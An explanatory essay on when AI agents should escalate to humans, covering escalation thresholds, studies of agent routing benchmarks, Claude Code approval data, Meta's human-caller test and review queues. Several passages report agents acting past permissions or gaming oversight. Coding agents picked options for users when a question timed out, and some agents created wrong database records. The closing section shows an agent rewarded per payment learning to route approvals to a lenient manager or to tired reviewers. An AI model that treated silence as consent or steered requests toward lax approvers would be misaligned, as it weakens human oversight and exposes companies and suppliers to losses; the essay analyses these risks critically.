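Kiyani and colleagues prove that under the best policy, an agent asks for help whenever the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold. This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure, because an agent can be very unsure about a question that its helper cannot answer either.

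Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices and may miss 20% of the useful help.

| Invoices | Number | Chance that help would correct an error | Errors that help would correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Unusual amounts | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Routine bills | 50 | 8% | 4 |

Help would correct 20 errors, and the agent is allowed to miss up to four of them. It should ask about every change of bank details and every unusual amount, which takes 50 questions, and handle the routine bills alone. If it were allowed to miss 50% of the errors, it would need to ask only about the 20 invoices with changed bank details.

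The limit implies a judgement about how much worse an error is than a question, even though this approach appears to avoid the need for one. Asking when the chance of a correction is 20% but not when it is 8% makes sense only if an error is between 5 and 12.5 times as bad as a question. With a different mix of invoices, the same 20% limit could imply a different ratio, so the people who choose the limit should check which trade-off it produces.

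### Why the agent must sometimes ask at random

The program doesn't know in advance how likely help is to be useful, so it gives each case a score and gradually adjusts the threshold. If the score $s_t$ reaches the current threshold $\lambda_t$, the agent always asks. Otherwise, it asks with a small probability $\mu$. After a question, the program compares the results with and without help and updates the threshold:

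$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta\,\frac{g_t}{p_t}\Big[(1-p_t)\,\mathbf 1_{s_t<\lambda_t}-\alpha\Big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's probability of asking, either 1 or $\mu$, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The threshold stays the same if the agent didn't ask or if the help was useless.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 20%, $\mu$ is 10% and $\eta$ is 0.05. The threshold rises by 0.01 when the agent asks about a high-scoring case and the help is useful. It falls by 0.35 when a random question about a low-scoring case turns out to be useful. The fall is much larger partly because each such case represents about ten similar ones, nine of which the agent would have handled alone.

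These changes balance when about 22% of the cases that need help score below the threshold. The agent asks for help at random in about a tenth of those cases, which leaves 20% missed, as intended. Without random questions, the agent would see useful help only in cases that score above the threshold. The threshold could then only rise, and the agent would ask less and less without finding out what it had missed. The bank that stopped sending alerts to an underrated analyst had a similar problem.

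Kiyani and colleagues prove that the missed-support error approaches its limit for any sequence of cases, even if the scores are poor, because poor scores only make the agent ask more often. But the guarantee needs a great deal of data. With the settings above and 95% confidence, it allows the error to exceed its limit by about 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would be useful, and by about six points after 100,000. With less data, evidence that the error stays near its limit has to come from experiments.

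### Three models and four kinds of help

The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, plans for household robots and competition mathematics. Help consisted of further information about the patient, database queries, details about the home or advice from a stronger language model. The tests therefore did not involve busy people who might answer late or wrongly.

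Three language models first decided for themselves when to ask. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of model and task. Its last column gives the share of useful help that the model would have missed if it had asked equally often but in randomly chosen cases.

| Model and task | Help would improve the result | Model asked | Useful help missed | Missed with random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
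| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, household plans | 42% | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 17% | 28% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20% | 54% | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |

In the first three rows, the model's choice of when to ask was no better than chance. Gemini chose better than chance in mathematics, but it asked for help on 65% of the problems, although help would have corrected only 4%.

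Kiyani and colleagues then set their program's limit to the share of useful help that each model had missed on each task, and compared the number of requests. A version that learned from each request's text which kinds of case benefited from help made fewer requests than the model had in all twelve combinations of model and task. A version that also used the model's own estimate of how likely help was to be useful made fewer in eleven. Using that estimate alone was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than the model had made by itself.

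This is good evidence that a program can learn when help is useful. The comparison favours the program, though, because it learned from the results of its requests while the models did not. The limits were also sometimes very lenient. For Qwen in diagnosis, the program only had to match a miss rate of 71%. The program could learn only because the tests showed whether help had corrected an error, which the invoice agent might not find out for months.

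More seriously, the method ignores cases in which help makes the result worse. In diagnosis, Qwen was right 37.4% of the time without extra information and 36.9% with it. Help corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, so it must have changed about 11.1% from right to wrong. The method counts only the corrections when deciding whether to ask. If asking colleagues had the same effect, an agent would do better to keep its first answer. Subtracting the probability of harm from the probability of benefit would address this.

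### Handing over in mid-answer

An agent can also detect that it is likely to fail while it is still working. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through an answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the system uses signs of uncertainty to update the probability that the finished answer will be right. It hands over the task when that probability falls below a threshold.

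Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where finishing alone and handing over have equal expected losses, misestimating this probability adds an average loss of at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average misestimate. If an error carries a loss of 100 and the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, misestimation adds at most 5 per decision on average.

In a simulation, Shaikh then disguised some of the small model's failures as successes. As the share of disguised failures rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the system no longer detected many of the cases that needed help.

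Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation supports this for confident errors. But the proof gives only an upper limit on the loss, because a wrong estimate does no harm unless it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

Handing tasks over gave encouraging results in a test with real models. On 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. When the system handed over 37% of the tasks, it solved 74.7%, compared with about 69% if it had chosen the same share at random. The system generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because it abandoned many failing answers early. But Shaikh counted tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters. Shaikh also did not vary calibration in this test, so the evidence that calibration matters comes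 from the proof and the simulation.

### Whose costs should count?

All these methods need someone to decide how bad an error is compared with a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat both as losses to one person, but in practice they often fall on different people. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent loses 10 in refunds after a wrong payment and 2 in support costs after each question. The company using the agent loses 100 after a wrong payment and 5 after each question. The supplier loses another 100 if its money goes to a fraudster.

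| Whose costs count | Cost of a question | Cost of a wrong payment | Agent acts alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Company | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| Company and supplier | 5 | 200 | 97.5% |

If the developer sets the threshold to suit itself, the agent will make payments when it is 90% confident, even though the company would want it to check first. If the company sets the threshold, the agent will make payments at 96% confidence, which is too risky once the supplier's loss is counted. Better calibration would not resolve either disagreement.

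The cost of human review is also easier to measure than the harm from an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates this cost from the reviewers' time and hourly rate. A platform can get those figures from its payroll, but it has no similar record of the harm to someone whose post it wrongly removes. A platform that relies on the figures it has will tend to escalate too little.

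Training can make it hard to see or change how an agent weighs errors against interruptions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to consult a stronger model, using a reward of 1 for a successful task minus a fixed penalty for each consultation. If the penalty is 0.05, consulting is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A user for whom failure is more serious would want a lower penalty, but the trained agent already reflects the designer's choice. Shaikh recommends keeping the estimate of success separate from these weights, so that people can change them without retraining the model.

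Expected cost also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 100, but a small firm might not survive the larger loss. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes an agent that serves as its user's proxy from one that works like an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy would naturally adopt its user's attitude to risk, while a tool could come with limits that its developer set and explained. Rethink Priorities also points out that developers have their own interest in avoiding reckless agents, which can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability.

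A reasonable arrangement would let users set the cost ratio for their own losses, but impose a minimum threshold where others could be harmed. The company could make its agent more cautious about paying suppliers, but could not let it act alone below 97.5%. Regulators, or contracts that suppliers help negotiate, would have to set that minimum, because the company and the developer both save money if the supplier's loss is underestimated.

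## Agents in organisations: who knows, who may decide and who answers

A well-chosen threshold determines when an agent should ask. In a company, the agent also has to find the right person, and one decision may need several people. The invoice with new bank details needed two, Ana for the facts and the finance director for permission to pay. The only person available may be Ben, who knows less than Ana and isn't authorised to approve the payment.

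Suppose Ana replies within a day 30% of the time and the director 50% of the time. If the agent asks both at once and their replies are independent, it has both answers within a day only 15% of the time. The director would also have to decide without knowing what Ana said. It is safer to ask Ana first, then send the director Ana's answer and anything she hadn't seen. Ben can still help, for example by telling the agent that Ana is on leave and who is covering for her.

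### Finding the colleague who can act

Most tests of agents skip this problem by giving the agent every tool and document. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, measured what happens when other participants hold them. They took eighteen customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and ran each in three settings. In the first, the agent held all fifteen tools for reading and changing a shop's records. In the second, one assistant held all the tools, and the agent had to send it requests. In the third, six participants each held some of the tools. The agent saw their names but not what each could do, and a participant who couldn't help never said who could.

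The tasks stayed the same, and success still depended on the final state of the database. Average success over four OpenAI models was 83% with direct access, 74% with one assistant and 45% with six participants. The table shows each model's results with six participants.

| Model | Success lost, compared with one assistant | Required participants the model got to act | Runs that ended without a needed fact, out of 54 |
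|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63 points | 27% | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 points | 53% | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 points | 68% | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 points | 75% | 10 |

The two 11-point losses could be due to chance, but eighteen tasks are too few to show that the stronger models lost nothing. Reaching the right participants was easier than getting them to act. Every model contacted at least 62% of the participants it needed, but GPT-5.2 got fewer than half that many to do what the task required. It also sent the most messages, so sending more didn't make up for poor requests or replies.

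Hsu and Lu argue more broadly that ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish models that differ greatly in this skill. With direct access or one assistant, none of the six pairs of models differed by more than chance could explain, but with six participants, five pairs did. They estimate that detecting the largest gap between models would take about 104 tasks with direct access and 249 with one assistant, but only about six when the tools are spread out. A company that chose a model by its score on a standard test could therefore pick one that does badly among its own departments. However, the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, and once they corrected for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.2's gaps from the other three models had clearly widened.

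In their own test, the agent failed 118 times with six participants. In 72 of those failures, it had approached the right participant but still lacked a fact it needed. A language model played every participant, so the problem may have been the agent's question or the participant's answer, and the records don't show which.

The third setting is also harsher than most offices, because real colleagues refer people on. An agent that approaches six strangers in random order asks an average of 2.5 wrong ones before the right one. If each wrong one could name the right colleague, the average would be 0.8. Hsu and Lu changed several things at once between the second and third settings. As a next experiment, they suggest giving the agent a list of who can do what. "Authority" in their test means only control of the tool that makes a change, not the right to refuse the change, as a finance director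 might have.

### Eleven agents, three of them approvers

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced EntCollabBench, a benchmark that does include approval. It simulates a company with eleven specialised roles in six departments. Three roles approve or reject requests on financial, legal and procurement grounds, using rules drawn from the software company GitLab's handbook and European data-protection law. The right decision can also be to demand a missing document. AI agents fill all eleven roles, including the approvers, so the benchmark provides evidence about routing work between programs but not about how people respond.

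Each agent has a separate tool for contacting each colleague it may delegate to, so it knows which colleagues exist, but it has to work out whose job each step is. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. No model completed more than 40% of the tasks involving approvals with several stages.

Strong models often did more than 80% of the individual roles' work correctly, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is in routing and passing on information. But some of the gap between individual accuracy and task completion arises because several agents must all be right. In single-stage tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents did their own part correctly 88% of the time. If each task needed three agents and their errors were independent, all three would be right 68% of the time, close to the 67% of these tasks that the model completed.

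The agent that maintains the company's help articles provides better evidence. Across models, it did its part correctly in 64% of cases when the task began with it and 46% when the task began with another agent. The tasks also differed in other ways, but many failures in the records began earlier in the chain. Agents passed on a task without the text of the article, named the wrong record, or tried to do the specialist's job themselves without the tools for it. Some agents couldn't find a record they were supposed to update and created a new one, which left a wrong entry in the company's system.

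A person at the end of such a chain would have the same trouble. A finance director who receives only "please approve this invoice" can't judge the payment well, however skilled she is.

Yu and colleagues also gave later approvers in a chain a summary of earlier decisions, to test whether those approvers would judge the case for themselves. In three-stage approvals, the first stage was right 61% of the time, but the first two were both right only 30% of the time. This drop could come from copying the earlier decision or from a harder second stage. In both benchmarks, every participant is always on duty, so neither tests how an agent handles a colleague's absence.

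### How often coding agents stop to ask

The AI company Anthropic analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which is a question of preference. Another 13% of stops were to clarify vague requests. Claude asked for missing passwords or access in 12% of stops and for approval in 11%, so almost a quarter concerned authority. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by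 hand.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. That caveat deserves more weight, because an agent could ask twice as often on hard tasks and still choose its moments at random within them. Checking this would require knowing which unasked questions would have prevented an error.

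New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. That fits both figures, but people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it different work.

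On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. They were therefore less involved in the tasks where an agent probably has the most to ask.

These figures can't show how well an agent chooses among colleagues, because a developer using Claude Code is usually the person who knows what the program should do, has the right to decide and is there to answer.

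### Meta's human callers

In September 2026 Meta tested a feature that let its personal agent, Muse, pass phone calls to human contractors who were strangers to the user. Muse can call American businesses to book a haircut, check stock or ask for a quote. Meta enabled the feature for half its employees, according to *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A Meta vice-president wrote that some tests suggested human callers could succeed 95% to 98% of the time. She said AI calls did worse but gave no figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

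Muse's conversational skill may explain only part of the difference. One employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI. The contractor in such a case may know no more than Muse about the insurance and has no special authority to decide anything, but businesses will talk to a person.

Employees objected that private information could reach the call centre by accident, and one wrote that the company was "one bug away" from a leak. Another learned from a transcript that the contractor negotiating his internet bill had made a racist reference. The vice-president apologised, admitted that Meta should not have begun without proper disclosures, and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesman said that employees' response had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to find such problems before a public release. *Meta Tests Muse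 AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a different worry, that the test would make Meta's AI look inadequate.

How much private information a contractor needs depends on the errand. Booking a haircut requires a name and a time, but negotiating a bill may require an account number and a billing history. An agent could weigh this exposure when deciding whether to ask a contractor, and send only what the call requires. The user decides whether to share the account details, so Muse should ask the user before it asks a contractor.

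AI companies have used hidden human help before. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of calls by Google's Duplex began with a human caller and people had to step in on 15% of the rest, so humans were involved in about 36% of calls. The AI search company Perplexity also used human checkers for its shopping agent but did not disclose how often they intervened.

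### When nobody answers

An approval tool needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds, and these rules differ widely. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes a tool that can hold a task for months while it waits for a response. The sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24, and the request expires after seven days. The reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log, so developers have to add the messages themselves.

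Developers also have to decide what an agent does when an approval request expires. One of Cloudflare's examples treats an empty reply as an expired request and stops. The guide's first example processes the expense without checking whether an approval arrived. If expired requests do return empty replies, code copied from that example would process every expense that nobody reviewed.

GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a stricter rule, under which a software release fails automatically if nobody approves it within 30 days. Coding agents have sometimes gone ahead without an answer instead. In July 2026 a developer complained in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* that the agent had asked which approach he preferred, waited 60 seconds and then chosen for him. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that the agent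 took whichever option was selected in the dialog box when time ran out. Anthropic has since made waiting the default. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* that it sometimes asked up to ten questions at once and moved on before he had finished answering.

Friday's designers found that neither waiting forever nor acting after a fixed time works for every decision. What an agent should do when nobody replies also depends on what it asked. If it asked about a preference, it can reasonably pick a default when the user can easily reverse the choice later. If it asked for permission, such as to make a payment, it shouldn't treat silence as approval, and should hold the payment or go to someone else with the authority to approve it. Holding can also do harm. tianpan.co's *When No One Answers the Escalation* points out that a stalled agent may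 be holding reserved stock or a half-built order.

### A queue for one reviewer

People can also fail to answer in time because agents ask them too much. Suppose one reviewer can handle $s$ requests an hour and receives $r$ an hour on average. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random (in the standard model, both follow an exponential distribution), the average time to clear a request, including the review itself, is

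$$W=\frac{1}{s-r}\text{ hours.}$$

The share of requests cleared within $t$ hours is $1-e^{-(s-r)t}$, which is the reviewer's availability for an agent that can wait that long. The table is for a reviewer who can handle 10 requests an hour.

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear a request | Cleared within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 99% |
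| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 63% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 39% |

When requests rise from 8 an hour to 9.5, the workload grows by less than a fifth, but the average time quadruples. The reviewer still has spare time on average at 9.5, but can't use a quiet quarter of an hour to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty inbox would do better at 9.5, and one who starts with yesterday's backlog could do worse. Requests from agents may also come in bursts, which lengthen the queue further, for example when one change to a supplier's system triggers hundreds of the same warning.

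An agent that considers only its own wait will ask too often. At 8 requests an hour, one extra request adds about 2.5 hours of waiting in total: half an hour for itself and two hours for the other requests. This added waiting is another form of the shadow price that the fraud-alert systems put on an analyst's time. At 9.5 requests an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average wait from two hours to under eight minutes.

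A cheaper way to shorten the queue is to have the one reviewer spend three minutes on each request instead of six. At 9.5 requests an hour, the average response time would fall below six minutes. A manager who looks only at response times would consider this an excellent result, even if the reviewer had stopped reading the requests.

### Approval without review

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if only 3% deserved refusal, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, because plans leave more room for taste.

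An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product, which now sends most of these decisions to an automated check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Even if developers caught several times more dangerous commands than the testers did, they would still approve many.

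An agent should ask less often when review is weak. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the invoice agent's threshold for asking falls from 95% to about 63%. Approving by reflex takes less time than a real review, which would raise the threshold somewhat, but the reviewer would still miss 86% of the errors.

If the number of requests caused the fall from 17% to 5%, an agent deciding whether to ask should also account for how asking affects later reviews, as with the tired fraud analysts.

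### Keeping records on colleagues

To choose between Ana and Ben, an agent needs records about them that they may not have agreed to. A log of replies shows when someone is at their desk, and a gap every Thursday afternoon could reveal a course of medical treatment. A log of wrong answers amounts to a performance review that the person was never told about. The employees at Meta were worried about users' information reaching contractors, but these records are about the helpers themselves.

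The benefit of the records can be smaller than it seems. In the original invoice example, deciding alone cost 30 points on average, asking Ana cost 24 and asking Ben cost 21. An agent with no records that chose between Ana and Ben at random would average 22.5, saving 7.5 of the possible 9 points without knowing anything about either of them individually. The records are worth more when colleagues differ more, for example if the alternative to Ana knew nothing about suppliers.

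An agent can also work with less personal data. It can estimate the chance of a reply within the hour from a shared calendar or stated office hours, without tracking anyone's location. People can list the subjects they know, and a company can count right answers by team and delete old counts. Each of these makes the agent's estimates less accurate. People may overrate their own knowledge, and a team's average doesn't show who its best expert is. But the agent's designers can roughly calculate that loss, as with Ana and Ben, and compare it with the intrusion of collecting more data.

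Keeping records of people's behaviour can also change that behaviour. Ben answers 90% of requests, so the agent sends him the most questions, which gives him a reason to answer more slowly. If his manager rewards quick replies, he has a reason to answer without thinking.

### The approver most likely to say yes

An agent that can choose its approver may learn to choose a lenient one. Suppose two managers both have authority to approve payments, and 90 of every 100 payments are sound. In the table, approving an unsound payment counts as a loss of 100 and refusing a sound one as a loss of 10.

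| | Lenient manager | Strict manager |
|---|---|---|
| Approves sound payments | 98% | 92% |
| Approves bad payments | 90% | 10% |
| Payments approved, out of 100 | 97.2 | 83.8 |
| Total loss | 918 | 172 |

If designers reward the agent for each payment it completes, it will learn to ask the lenient manager, who costs the company over five times as much. This can happen without the agent intending to avoid scrutiny, because a quick yes counts as high availability and the lenient manager's approvals look correct until the bad payments come to light. In the same way, the agent could learn to ask late in the day if reviewers refuse less after fifty requests.

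Better estimates of who will approve would make this worse, because the agent would use them to choose its approver. It helps if a rota or a random draw picks the approver from the people entitled to approve, while the agent still chooses whom to consult for facts. The company can then compare approvers fairly, as with randomly assigned fraud alerts. It can also plant bad requests to measure how many each person catches, as Anthropic's experiment did. Estimating a catch rate near 14% to within ten percentage points would require about 45 planted requests per approver, which would take time away from real ones.
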